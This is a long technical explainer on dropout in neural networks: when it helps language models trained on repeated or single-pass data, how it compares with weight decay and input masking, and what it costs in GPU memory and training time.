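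There is no fixed number of training examples at which dropout starts to work. Srivastava and colleagues applied it to a genetics dataset with only 2,932 training examples, where the task was to predict how cells splice RNA. They scored predictions in bits, where higher is better. An ordinary network with early stopping, which halts training when validation results get worse, scored 440, and a network with dropout scored 567. A Bayesian neural network scored 623. It was slower to train and to use, but the extra time may be acceptable for a dataset this small.

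Zhao also found that a smaller gap between training and test results does not always mean a better model. Suppose a network has a training error of 2% and a test error of 6%, and dropout changes these to 7% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1, but the network now makes more mistakes on new data. The gap helps diagnose overfitting, but two models should be compared by their held-out results.

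### Language models that see each example once

In single-epoch training, each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch before the update is already a loss on unseen data. There is almost no gap between training and held-out loss for dropout to close, but its penalty still pulls the weights away from the values that fit best, and its masks still make the updates noisier.

Liu and colleagues tested this directly. They pretrained a BERT model, which learns to fill in hidden words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained two models from the Pythia family, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. (The paper's main text calls the first model BERT-base, while an appendix says BERT-Large.) They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and used four measures:

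- the loss on held-out text, for all the models
- BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena, for the Pythia models. It checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- SQuAD, a question-answering test, for BERT after fine-tuning
- MNLI, for BERT after fine-tuning. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

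The models pretrained without dropout did better on all four evaluations, although the difference on MNLI was marginal. Liu and colleagues also trained the larger Pythia model at dropout rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.3, using three random seeds for each. Higher rates gave worse loss. Even at 0.15, the model learned more slowly and less steadily than without dropout.

These results apply only to pretraining, since every BERT model used dropout during fine-tuning. The largest model Liu and colleagues trained had 1.4 billion parameters. They expect the result to hold for larger models in similar conditions, but acknowledge that overfitting increases with the number of parameters.

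Dropout might still be useful if it is on only at the start of training. In 2023, a group led by Zhuang Liu proposed this "early dropout" to reduce underfitting, where a model fits even its training data poorly. They reported that it helped, and that leaving dropout on throughout training weakened the effect.

The single-epoch experiments did not reproduce that benefit. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on for the first 77,821 of about 220,000 steps, or 35% of training, and then switched it off. The resulting models were worse than those trained without dropout. They tried only this cut-off, so a much shorter early phase might do less harm. But the best schedules in Mori and Mignacco's solvable model started without dropout and added it later.

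### Language models that repeat their data

Developers are running short of good new text, so many now train on the same text more than once. This brings back the conditions in which dropout first worked.

Gao and colleagues, who trained their models for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens, also compared dropout with weight decay. The table gives accuracy on six tasks that test reading and common sense. One of them, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

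| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weight decay of 0.1 | 46.83 | 44.05 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 | 50.82 |
| Feed-forward dropout of 0.1 | 51.30 | 56.63 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, for much the same purpose as an L2 penalty. Dropout and weight decay both clearly improved on the baseline. Most of dropout's lead over weight decay came from LAMBADA. On the other five tasks, dropout averaged 50.2% and weight decay 49.8%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs.

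The baseline also shows that overfitting can appear in the loss long before it affects other scores. Its held-out loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps (28 epochs), but its task scores did not start to fall until about 30,000 steps (84 epochs). Gao and colleagues do not say when in training they measured the accuracies. If they measured them at the end, the baseline had been getting worse for about 36 epochs, and stopping it earlier would have recovered part of the difference.

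Jha and colleagues varied how often the training data repeated by fixing the total number of training tokens for each model size and changing how many were unique. At a repetition rate of 32, for example, a model trained on a total of 1.6 billion tokens went through the same 50 million tokens 32 times. They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

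The following results are for models with 80 million active parameters, trained without dropout. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and the held-out loss is also an average over 11 collections of text.

| | Training loss, no repetition | Training loss, 32 repetitions | Held-out loss, no repetition | Held-out loss, 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
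| Mixture of experts | 4.26 | 3.17 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

Repeating data lowered the training loss and raised the held-out loss, the usual sign of overfitting. The small gap between the two losses without repetition probably comes from differences between the held-out collections and the training mix. Dense models began to get slightly worse at 8 repetitions and were much worse above 64. Mixture-of-experts models were already noticeably worse at 4, and at 32 they lost their advantage over dense models. The damage depended mainly on total parameters, including those of experts that were inactive for a given token, so the risk for a mixture-of-experts model is best judged by its total size.

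Jha and colleagues then applied dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the output of each sub-layer. High rates made the models worse when there was little repetition, as in the single-epoch experiments. With heavy repetition, high rates greatly reduced the damage it caused, and mixture-of-experts models could again beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. But no form of regularisation matched the results of training on the same number of fresh tokens.

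Researchers have also tried zeroing the entire feed-forward output for a randomly chosen token, a method related to layer dropout. When the training data was repeated many times, this worked about as well as ordinary dropout, and with little repetition it did less harm. This makes it worth trying when some parts of the training data repeat much more often than others.

Training mixtures often repeat some sources more than others. Jha and colleagues note that GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on its main web collection less than once. In their experiments, they mixed fresh web text with a repeated collection of either code or scientific papers. The fresh text reduced the effect of repeating the papers, but the loss on held-out code rose in the usual way whatever the proportions. Averaging the loss over all the data could hide this kind of overfitting.

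### Dropout compared with weight decay

The value of weight decay also depends on how often the training data is repeated. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without weight decay on 96 billion tokens in total. When all the tokens were unique, removing weight decay did no harm and made learning faster. When the models saw 1 billion unique tokens 96 times, removing it made next-token models much worse. Some weight decay is still useful in a single epoch, because without it the weights grow larger and can cause numerical errors in low-precision arithmetic.

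Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much weight decay helps with repeated data. Jha and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.4 and found no difference larger than the noise. Xu, Wu and colleagues searched values up to 6.4 in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* and found that strong weight decay was essential. With 100 million unique tokens, their best values ranged from 0.4 for a model with 72 million parameters to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion.

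The ranges overlap at 0.4, but the same value has very different effects at different learning rates. Both studies used the AdamW optimiser, which updates each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $u$ the step that the optimiser computes from the gradients. Each update therefore shrinks the weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$. Over $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of its original size.

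In the table, the row for Jha and colleagues uses their strongest setting and a model with 200 million active parameters. The row for Xu and colleagues uses their best setting for a model with 257 million. The step counts follow from the batch sizes and token budgets.

| | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Peak learning rate $\eta$ | Shrinkage per step $\eta\lambda$ | Steps $T$ | $\eta\lambda T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
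| Jha and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.00016 | 3,800 | 0.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 43,000 | 6.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 6,100 | 9.8 |

Under the strongest weight decay that Jha and colleagues tried, a weight that received no gradient would still have more than half its original size at the end of training, compared with less than 1% in either of the other studies. Gao and colleagues used almost the same shrinkage per step as Jha and colleagues, but trained for about 11 times as many steps and saw a clear benefit. The negative result therefore probably reflects the range that Jha and colleagues tested, and does not show that weight decay fails on repeated data. Jha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut an estimate of overfitting by about 70% at high repetition rates. The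 increase also raised the loss somewhat when the data were not repeated.

It is harder to say whether dropout or weight decay works better. Xu and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 in all their models. With weight decay of 0.1, their 257-million-parameter model reached a held-out loss of 3.88 at the best number of epochs. Tuning weight decay, learning rate and epochs together lowered the loss to 3.42. The other settings therefore still mattered with mild dropout, although the higher learning rate may account for some of the improvement.

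Gao and colleagues gained much more from a dropout rate of 0.1, but their model had 5 unique tokens per parameter, compared with about 0.4 for this one. A model is likely to need stronger regularisation when data is scarcer. The settings Xu and colleagues chose fit this pattern. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best weight decay fell from 3.2 with 100 million unique tokens to 0.8 with 400 million.

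None of these studies tuned dropout and weight decay together over wide ranges. Gao and colleagues tried several values of each but reported no results for dropout combined with stronger weight decay, so for now the safest course is to tune both.

### Hiding parts of the input

Another option is input masking, which hides whole tokens during training so that the model has to make its prediction from the rest of the text. Ordinary dropout removes individual numbers from a token's vector, which usually leaves enough information to identify the token. Dropping pixels on MNIST was an early version of input masking.

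Interest in masking input tokens grew because of diffusion language models, which learn to restore text from which random tokens are missing. These models overfit less than ordinary ones when training data are repeated. To find out why, Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of masked input to an ordinary next-token model. Its held-out loss and task scores nearly matched the diffusion model's, so the masking seems to explain most of the difference. Their average accuracies were 47.98% and 48.08%, better than the baseline's 46.83% but well below the result with feed-forward dropout.

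Hiding 10% of the tokens did not fully prevent overfitting, but hiding 30% or 50% did. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing a new proportion between 0 and 100% for each sequence. This gave a higher loss at first, but the loss later fell faster than with fixed proportions.

Xu and colleagues asked whether masking still helps once weight decay is strong enough. They trained each model on both the original text $x$ and a masked copy $\tilde{x}$, using the loss

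$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + 0.4\,L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x}),$$

where $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. For each sequence, they drew the proportion of hidden tokens at random between 0 and 50%. The table gives the held-out loss with 100 million unique tokens.

| Parameters | One epoch | Tuned epochs, weight decay and learning rate | The same with input masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 4.866 | 3.616 | 3.614 |
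| 257 million | 5.026 | 3.422 | 3.405 |
| 1.4 billion | 5.303 | 3.340 | 3.308 |

Most of the improvement came from repeating the data with well-tuned settings. Masking added a smaller gain, which increased with model size and appeared with all five random seeds at every size. Xu and colleagues estimate that this gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Masking requires a second forward pass for every batch, so it makes sense only when data are scarcer than computing power.

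There is less evidence that masking improves performance on other tasks. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. But guessing at random would score 50%, so the model was worse than chance without masking and only slightly better than chance with it.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Count how often training repeats the data. Divide the number of examples or tokens that the model will process by the number of unique ones, and do this separately for each source. If every source appears only once, leave dropout off.
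2. Train a baseline without dropout. At regular intervals, measure its loss on a fixed sample of the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, with all masks off. Keep the checkpoint with the best held-out result.
3. Use the two losses to decide whether the model is overfitting, as in the table below.
4. If it is, look for more data before adding regularisation. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection, and they expect a compromise between the two to do better still.
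5. Tune dropout together with weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs.
6. Compare the best model with dropout against the best model without it, and repeat both with several random seeds.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still falling | Still falling | Training is unfinished | Continue without dropout |
| High and level | High and level | Underfitting | Less regularisation or a larger model |
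| Falling | Rising | Overfitting | More data, then dropout and weight decay |
| Near zero even with dropout | High | Too few examples for this model | A pretrained or smaller model |

For a transformer that repeats its data many times, feed-forward dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are reasonable first choices. Weight decay needs a wide search, for example over 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 with a learning rate of 0.001. Combining these with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 gives nine runs, three of which have no dropout. Those three matter most for the decision because they show how well weight decay works without dropout. If the best result is at the edge of the range, the search should continue in that direction.

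The comparison also has to be fair to both methods. Any regulariser will look good against a baseline that keeps training long after its held-out loss starts to rise, or one whose architecture was chosen to suit dropout, as in 2012. For small labelled datasets, a narrower network without dropout is worth including, since it may do as well and needs less compute to run.

Confirming a small difference takes runs with several seeds. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, the loss of dense models trained for 32 epochs varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 on one collection of web text and 0.10 on code. A difference of 0.03 between a single pair of runs would therefore be weak evidence. The measure should also match the model's purpose, because the loss can start to rise and task scores can start to fall dozens of epochs apart.

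A dropout rate that works in a small trial may not suit the final model. According to Jha and colleagues, a 2023 study by Xue and colleagues found that dropout reduced the harm from repeated data, but that its rate needed retuning as models grew. If the small trial also uses less data, it should repeat that data as many times as the full run does, because a trial that uses its data only once would favour leaving dropout off.

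## Counting what dropout costs in memory and time

Standard dropout does not reduce the arithmetic or memory needed for training, even though a dropout rate of 0.5 sets half of a layer's activations to zero in every step. Each step is usually slower and uses more memory than it would without dropout.

### The stored model

Dropout removes no weights and its masks are gone at test time, so the saved network is the same size with or without it.

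Dropout can lead to a larger model if the designer follows the advice to widen layers to make up for the dropped units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, both hidden layers of the MNIST network would grow from 800 to 1,600 units, which gives 784 × 1,600 + 1,600 × 1,600 + 1,600 × 10 = 3,830,400 weights. That is about three times as many as before, and the extra weights remain after training.

### Why a processor still multiplies the zeros

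Most networks train on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. A layer's main calculation is a matrix product $XW$, where $X$ holds the activations, with one row per example and one column per unit, and $W$ holds the weights. Lo (2024), in *Efficient Sparse Training with Structured Dropout*, describes how a GPU does this efficiently. It divides the matrices into tiles, which are rectangular blocks that it loads and multiplies as units. For each tile of the output, a group of threads does the following:

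1. Load one tile of $X$ and one tile of $W$ from the GPU's large, slow main memory into a small, fast memory.
2. Multiply the two tiles and add the result to a running total.
3. Move along $X$ and down $W$ to the next pair of tiles, and repeat until none are left.

If both matrices are 1,024 by 1,024 and the tiles are 128 by 128, the output has 64 tiles and each needs eight pairs of input tiles, so the GPU does 512 tile multiplications. Each time it loads a number, it uses that number 128 times before discarding it. This reuse is essential because reading from main memory is usually the bottleneck.

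The GPU can skip a pair of tiles only if the tile of $X$ is all zeros, because it has to load the whole tile if even one entry is nonzero. If each activation is dropped independently with probability $p$, a tile of $n$ activations is all zeros with probability $p^n$.

| Tile | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 | About 2 in 3 |
| 128 by 128 | 10<sup>−16384</sup> | 2<sup>−16384</sup>, about 10<sup>−4932</sup> | About 10<sup>−750</sup> |

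At a dropout rate of 0.5, about 8,192 of the 16,384 values in a 128 by 128 tile are zero. In practice, a tile is never all zeros, so its computation can't be skipped. Masks that drop whole tiles would allow skipping, but they are a different form of dropout.

Skipping part of a tile does not work either. When dropout removes a unit for one example, the unit's outgoing weights have no effect on that example, but the other examples in the tile probably still use them. The GPU could skip those weights only if dropout removed that unit for all 128 examples, which has a probability of 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>.

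A program could instead check each activation and multiply only the nonzero ones. But GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying small dense blocks, and a program typically can't use them when the zeros are scattered. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores at 16-bit precision, and about 60 trillion on its ordinary cores. At these peak speeds, a program that skipped half the multiplications but ran on the ordinary cores would take about eight times as long as one that did them all on the tensor cores. It would have to skip 94% of them to match that speed.

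Dropout on attention weights doesn't avoid computing the attention scores, because the softmax uses every score in a row to calculate each weight in that row. Even ideal hardware could save work only in the later step, where the weights multiply the tokens' value vectors, by skipping the multiplications for dropped weights.

### How many zeros a speedup takes

Researchers have gained efficiency from sparse activations, but with far more zeros than dropout creates. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) note that official software for sparse operations often runs slower than dense multiplication on modern GPUs, partly because finding the nonzero values and recording their positions takes time. The team wrote GPU programs that do this while the matrix multiplication is still producing its output, and trained language models with ReLU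 and a penalty on the size of the activations.

In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, on average fewer than 30 of the 5,632 hidden units in each feed-forward layer were active for a token, compared with 2,816 under dropout at a rate of 0.5. With such extreme sparsity, a model with 2 billion parameters trained 21.9% faster, partly because the memory savings allowed larger batches, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained 1.5% slower.

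Activation zeros have also sped up networks on ordinary processors (CPUs). Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020) reported in *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference* that extra zeros brought no speedup on common CPU or GPU software at the time. They wrote an algorithm for CPUs that more than doubled the speed of some image networks. But it speeds up trained networks, using the zeros that ReLU produces, and dropout produces no zeros after training.

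### Hardware that skips two values in every four

Some GPUs can skip scattered zeros if the zeros follow a strict pattern. NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores require at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring entries, a format known as 2:4 sparsity. *Samoyeds* (2025) describes the storage format, which packs the kept values together and records their positions within each group in 2-bit codes. For 16-bit numbers, a group shrinks from 64 bits to 36. The hardware then multiplies only the kept values, which doubles throughput, according to *SlideSparse* (2026).

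A rate of 0.5 gives two zeros in four on average, but the hardware needs at least two in every group. Of the 16 equally likely masks for four entries, six have exactly two zeros, four have three and one has four. A group therefore qualifies with probability 11/16. A row of 1,024 activations contains 256 groups, and the probability that they all qualify is

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{16}\right)^{256} \approx 2 \times 10^{-42}.$$

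A program could force the pattern by discarding surplus values from the other groups. Groups would then keep an average of 1.625 values instead of 2, which raises the dropout rate from 0.5 to about 0.59. This would also no longer be standard dropout, because the entries in a group would not be dropped independently.

Lower dropout rates fit even less well, and at a rate of 0.1 only about 5% of groups of four have two or more zeros. *SlideSparse* reports that patterns with fewer zeros, such as two in every eight, have no hardware support and normally run as dense multiplications. Its method splits such patterns into overlapping groups of four and made one language model 1.33 times as fast, but it applies to pruned weights, whose zeros, unlike dropout's, stay in the same place.

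The backward pass adds another constraint. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros have to follow the pattern along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. In the forward pass, a layer sums over its input units, so each example needs two zeros among every four neighbouring units. To compute the gradient of the weights, the layer sums over examples, so the same mask would also need to give each unit two zeros among every four neighbouring examples.

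The 2:4 pattern suits activations much better when nearly all of them are zero. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) used it in a model with squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output, where 84% to 98% of the feed-forward activations were zero. If 90% of activations are zero at random positions, 99.6% of groups of four already have the required two or more zeros, so forcing the other groups to fit discards very little.

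### What compressing activations could save

Training programs keep most activations from the forward pass in memory because the backward pass uses them. The zeros from dropout could reduce the memory needed to store these activations, even if the arithmetic stays dense.

A simple format stores a bitmap, with one bit per activation to show whether it is zero, followed by the kept values. For 16-bit activations, this uses an average of $1 + 16(1-p)$ bits per activation. The table compares this format with other ways of storing the input to a layer that follows dropout.

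| Bits per activation | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All values | 16 | 16 |
| All values and a one-byte mask | 24 | 24 |
| Bitmap and kept values | 9 | 15.4 |
| Kept values, each with a 16-bit position | 16 | 28.8 |

In theory, at a dropout rate of 0.5, the bitmap format takes 44% less space than the values alone and 62% less than the values with a one-byte mask. At a rate of 0.1, it takes only 4% less than the values alone. Formats that record a position for every kept value are a poor choice at either rate.

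In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted the bitmap format for GPUs. Their version divides the activations into 64-by-64 tiles and stores a 32-bit number per tile to show where that tile's values begin, which adds 1/128 of a bit per activation. Dense storage takes 1.776 times as much memory as this format when half the entries are zero, and the same amount when about 6% are zero.

A storage format that keeps only positive values reduced peak memory by 26% in a test on the zeros that ReLU produces. The test used a stack of eight feed-forward blocks with half the activations zero and 32,000 rows of input, and the running time stayed within about 1.5% of the dense version. The format would need a small change to work for dropout, because it would discard the negative values that other activation functions produce. In a separate test with 90% zeros, compressed sparse row, a standard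 format that stores the positions of nonzero values, reached a peak of 15,859 MiB, compared with 11,344 MiB for dense storage.

Common software does not compress dropout's output, partly because the next layer takes a dense matrix as input. A program that compressed the activations would have to expand them again before or during the backward multiplication. Both steps also take time. For a 1 GiB matrix with half its entries zero, Zhu and colleagues measured 3.5 milliseconds to compress and 2.2 to expand, using programs more than seven times as fast as a plain PyTorch version.

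The size of the compressed data also varies. The CPU normally reserves memory for the GPU, so it would first have to wait for the GPU to count the nonzero values. Zhu and colleagues avoid the wait by reserving one large buffer in advance. For dropout, the buffer size should be easy to choose because the count is almost constant. Out of a million activations at a dropout rate of 0.5, the number kept has a standard deviation of 500, so reserving 0.6% more than the average would leave a margin of six standard deviations.

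Andoorveedu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tempo* that PyTorch uses eight bits for each true-or-false value. A bitmap can pack eight of these values into a byte, but packing and unpacking them slows the program down. Most of the possible saving also disappears at the low dropout rates that transformers typically use.

### How masks add to a transformer's memory

In a straightforward implementation, dropout increases the memory that training needs. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) lists everything that one transformer layer has to keep for the backward pass, from which we can calculate how much is due to dropout.

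Let $s$ be the number of tokens in a sequence, $b$ the number of sequences in a batch, $h$ the length of each token's vector, and $a$ the number of attention heads. Each head gives every token a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to get the attention weights, which it uses to average the values. In each head, every token has a weight for every token in its sequence, including itself, so a layer has $as^2b$ attention weights. Each activation takes two bytes, and each mask entry takes one byte.

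| Kept for the backward pass, in bytes | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the queries, keys and values | $2sbh$ | $2sbh$ |
| Queries and keys | $4sbh$ | $4sbh$ |
| Attention weights after the softmax | $2as^2b$ | $2as^2b$ |
| Mask for the attention weights | $as^2b$ | – |
| Attention weights after dropout | $2as^2b$ | – |
| Values | $2sbh$ | $2sbh$ |
| Input to the attention output layer | $2sbh$ | $2sbh$ |
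| Mask for the attention output | $sbh$ | – |
| Inputs to the two feed-forward layers | $10sbh$ | $10sbh$ |
| Input to the activation function | $8sbh$ | $8sbh$ |
| Mask for the feed-forward output | $sbh$ | – |
| Inputs to two layer normalisations | $4sbh$ | $4sbh$ |
| **Total** | $34sbh + 5as^2b$ | $32sbh + 2as^2b$ |

Taking out the common factor gives

$$\text{with dropout: } sbh\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right), \qquad \text{without: } sbh\left(32 + \frac{2as}{h}\right).$$

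Korthikanti and colleagues give the formula with dropout. The one without it is a calculation from their list and not a measurement.

With dropout, the program stores the attention weights twice because two steps of the backward pass need different versions. The gradient of the softmax depends on the weights before dropout, and the gradient of the values depends on the weights after it. Without dropout, the two versions are the same, so the program keeps one copy.

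GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has $a = 96$ and $h = 12{,}288$, and Korthikanti and colleagues use $s = 2{,}048$. Then $as/h = 16$, and a layer stores 114 units of $sbh$ with dropout and 64 without, an increase of 78%. For one sequence, a unit is 24 MiB, so the extra 50 units take about 1.2 GiB per layer, or 112.5 GiB over all 96 layers. That is more than one of the study's 80 GB GPUs can hold, though training at this scale splits the activations across many GPUs.

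Dropout on the attention weights accounts for 48 of the 50 extra units, and its share grows with sequence length. With the other dimensions fixed, dropout adds 35% at 512 tokens and 121% at 8,192. The dropout rate does not appear in the formula, because the mask takes as much space at a rate of 0.1 as at 0.5.

The list omits dropout inside the feed-forward sub-layer. The hidden layer there is four times as wide, so the dropout mask would add another 4 units. The dropout output would take no extra memory, because it replaces the activations that the second feed-forward layer already had to keep.

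### Recomputing instead of storing

Most of this extra memory is avoidable. Andoorveedu and colleagues store the mask and the attention weights from before dropout, then multiply them again in the backward pass to recover the weights after dropout. This removes the $2as^2b$ term for the second copy and reduces the total in the GPT-3 calculation from 114 units to 82.

Korthikanti and colleagues go further and recompute the attention weights themselves in the backward pass. This leaves 34 units in memory and adds 2.7% to the arithmetic for GPT-3. Attention suits recomputation because it produces a lot of data with relatively little arithmetic.

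*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a now-standard way to compute attention. The method computes the attention weights in small blocks in the GPU's fast memory, applies dropout to each block there, and never writes the full matrix of weights to main memory.

The backward pass needs the same mask as the forward pass. FlashAttention recreates it with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting state. FlashAttention saves that state in the forward pass and restores it in the backward pass, so the extra memory for attention grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square.

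The same method works for any dropout layer. Triton's *Low-Memory Dropout*, a tutorial for a GPU programming language, replaces the stored mask with a single 32-bit seed. A software library from the UXL Foundation computes each mask entry as

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{PRNG}(\text{seed}, \text{offset}, j) > p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where PRNG is the generator and the offset allows one seed to produce many different masks. Each entry depends only on these numbers and its own position $j$, so the GPU can compute the entries in any order and all at once.

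This table applies the methods to the GPT-3 dimensions.

| Units of $sbh$ per layer | With dropout | Without dropout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 114 | 64 | 78% |
| Recompute the attention weights after dropout | 82 | 64 | 28% |
| Recompute all attention weights, or use FlashAttention | 34 | 32 | 6% |
| Also regenerate the other two masks | 32 | 32 | 0% |

The 78% figure therefore applies to older or simpler implementations. With fused attention, which combines all the steps in one GPU program, dropout uses little extra memory.

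### The time to generate random numbers

Regenerating the mask saves memory but takes more time, because the GPU generates every random number twice, once in each pass. With GPT-3's dimensions, one layer has about 403 million attention weights per sequence, and each needs a random number. The masks for the two sub-layer outputs together need only about 50 million.

In *Reducing the Cost of Dropout in Flash-Attention by Hiding RNG with GEMM*, Ma, Liu and Krashinsky (2024) report that on H100 GPUs, dropout doubles the time for attention in implementations like FlashAttention and makes training as a whole take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Most of the added time goes into generating the random numbers. Applying a finished mask added only 12% to the attention time on average.

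In measurements of fused attention, only 10% to 20% of the time spent generating random numbers overlapped with other work, even though the GPU generates them on its ordinary cores and multiplies matrices on its tensor cores. Ma and colleagues explain that attention is limited by how many instructions the GPU can start in each clock cycle, not by the tensor cores. The softmax needs many small instructions, and random number generation competes with them for the same slots.

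"Reducing the Cost of Dropout in Flash-Attention by Hiding RNG with GEMM" proposes generating the masks during the large matrix multiplications that come before attention, which leave free most of the GPU capacity that mask generation needs. In the paper's tests, this slowed the multiplications by 4% and the random number generation by 50%, but the two ran at the same time. The paper's performance model predicts that one transformer layer with the dimensions of Llama 3 would run 1.22 times as fast as with fused dropout, which generates the masks inside the attention kernel. The speedup for the whole layer was not measured, because the GPU tests overlapped random number generation with only one of the four matrix multiplications.

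Generating the masks early brings back the need to store them, but at one bit per entry instead of one byte. For GPT-3, this takes 48 MiB per layer for each sequence, or $2sbh$ bytes.

A simpler random number generator also saves some time. The usual algorithm, Philox, scrambles a counter in several rounds. Cutting the rounds from seven to three reduced the time for generating the numbers separately by only 33%. The improvement was smaller within fused attention, because the number of instructions fell less than the amount of arithmetic.

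Dropout is likely to take up a larger share of each training step on newer hardware if matrix multiplication gets faster and random number generation does not. *FlashAttention-4* reports that tensor-core throughput rose from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations per second between NVIDIA's H100 and B200, while the number of units for functions such as exponentials stayed the same.

Gao and colleagues got the best results from dropout in the feed-forward sub-layers. Using it only there avoids the part of its memory and time use that grows with the square of the sequence length.

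### More steps to train

Dropout can also increase the number of training steps. Srivastava and colleagues found that a network with dropout typically takes two to three times as long to train as the same network without it. They attributed this mainly to the noisy updates.

Lo measured training times for several small models, ending each run when its validation results stopped improving. The MNIST figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

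| Model and data | Minutes without dropout | Minutes with dropout | Validation loss without | Validation loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.166 | 0.080 |
| Vision transformer, Fashion MNIST | 20.2 | 38.1 | 0.419 | 0.396 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 1.669 | 1.524 |
| Language model, Shakespeare | 6.5 | 46.8 | 1.643 | 1.448 |

Training took between 1.4 and 7.2 times as long with dropout, but this difference combines slower steps, slower learning and a later stopping point. The Shakespeare model without dropout stopped after 6.5 minutes because it had begun to overfit, while the one with dropout went on to reach a much lower loss. Much of the extra time therefore improved the model. Comparing how long each run took to reach the same validation loss would be fairer, but Lo does not report those times.

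In the single-epoch experiments of Liu and colleagues, models with dropout took longer to train and ended with a worse loss than models without it.

### Measuring the overhead on your own model

The extra memory and time dropout needs depend on the model, the GPU and the software, so they are worth measuring directly. The following procedure adapts the one Zhu and colleagues used for their memory tests.

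1. Build two versions of the model with the same weights. In one, replace every dropout layer with a layer that does nothing, and turn off attention dropout.
2. Put both in training mode and give them the same batch, with the size and sequence length of the real training run.
3. Run a few complete steps to warm up, because the first ones include setup work.
4. Reset the memory counter, run a forward and a backward pass, and read the peak. In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()` and `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` do this.
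5. Time several more steps. Call `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before starting and stopping the clock, because the CPU can move on while the GPU is still working.
6. Repeat the measurement at least five times for each version, and compare the difference between the versions with the variation between repeats.

The memory formula helps to interpret the result. Suppose a model has 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of length 768, and trains at 16-bit precision on eight sequences of 1,024 tokens. A unit of $sbh$ is then 6 MiB. With fused attention and stored masks for the sub-layer outputs, dropout should add about 2 × 6 × 12 = 144 MiB. If it adds about 3,600 MiB, the program is storing the attention masks and the second copy of the attention weights, and switching to fused attention should remove most of the extra memory. Some libraries may choose a different attention program when dropout is on,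 so it also helps to check that both versions use the same one.

Changing the dropout rate tests whether the zeros save time or memory. With standard dropout, step time and peak memory should be about the same at rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If they fall as the rate rises, the software is skipping or compressing some of the zeros.

These measurements cover the memory and time used by a single training step. To find the effect on total training time, one can plot the held-out loss of both versions against hours of training and compare when each reaches the loss the project needs.

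## Dropping whole blocks or layers to save training time

Dropout can save training time if it randomly drops whole groups of activations that the hardware processes together. The processor can then skip all the computation for a dropped group, which it cannot do when the zeros are scattered. Researchers have tried groups ranging from one tile of a matrix to a complete layer.

| Mask | What one decision covers | What the processor can skip |
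|---|---|---|
| Standard dropout | One unit, for one example | Nothing |
| Tile mask | 128 units, for 128 examples or tokens | The multiplications for one tile |
| Shared unit mask | One unit, for the whole batch | One column of activations and one row of weights |
| Slice | A run of neighbouring units, for the whole batch | The same for each unit, without copying any weights |
| Layer dropout | A whole layer, for one sequence or one batch | All the layer's work on that sequence or batch |

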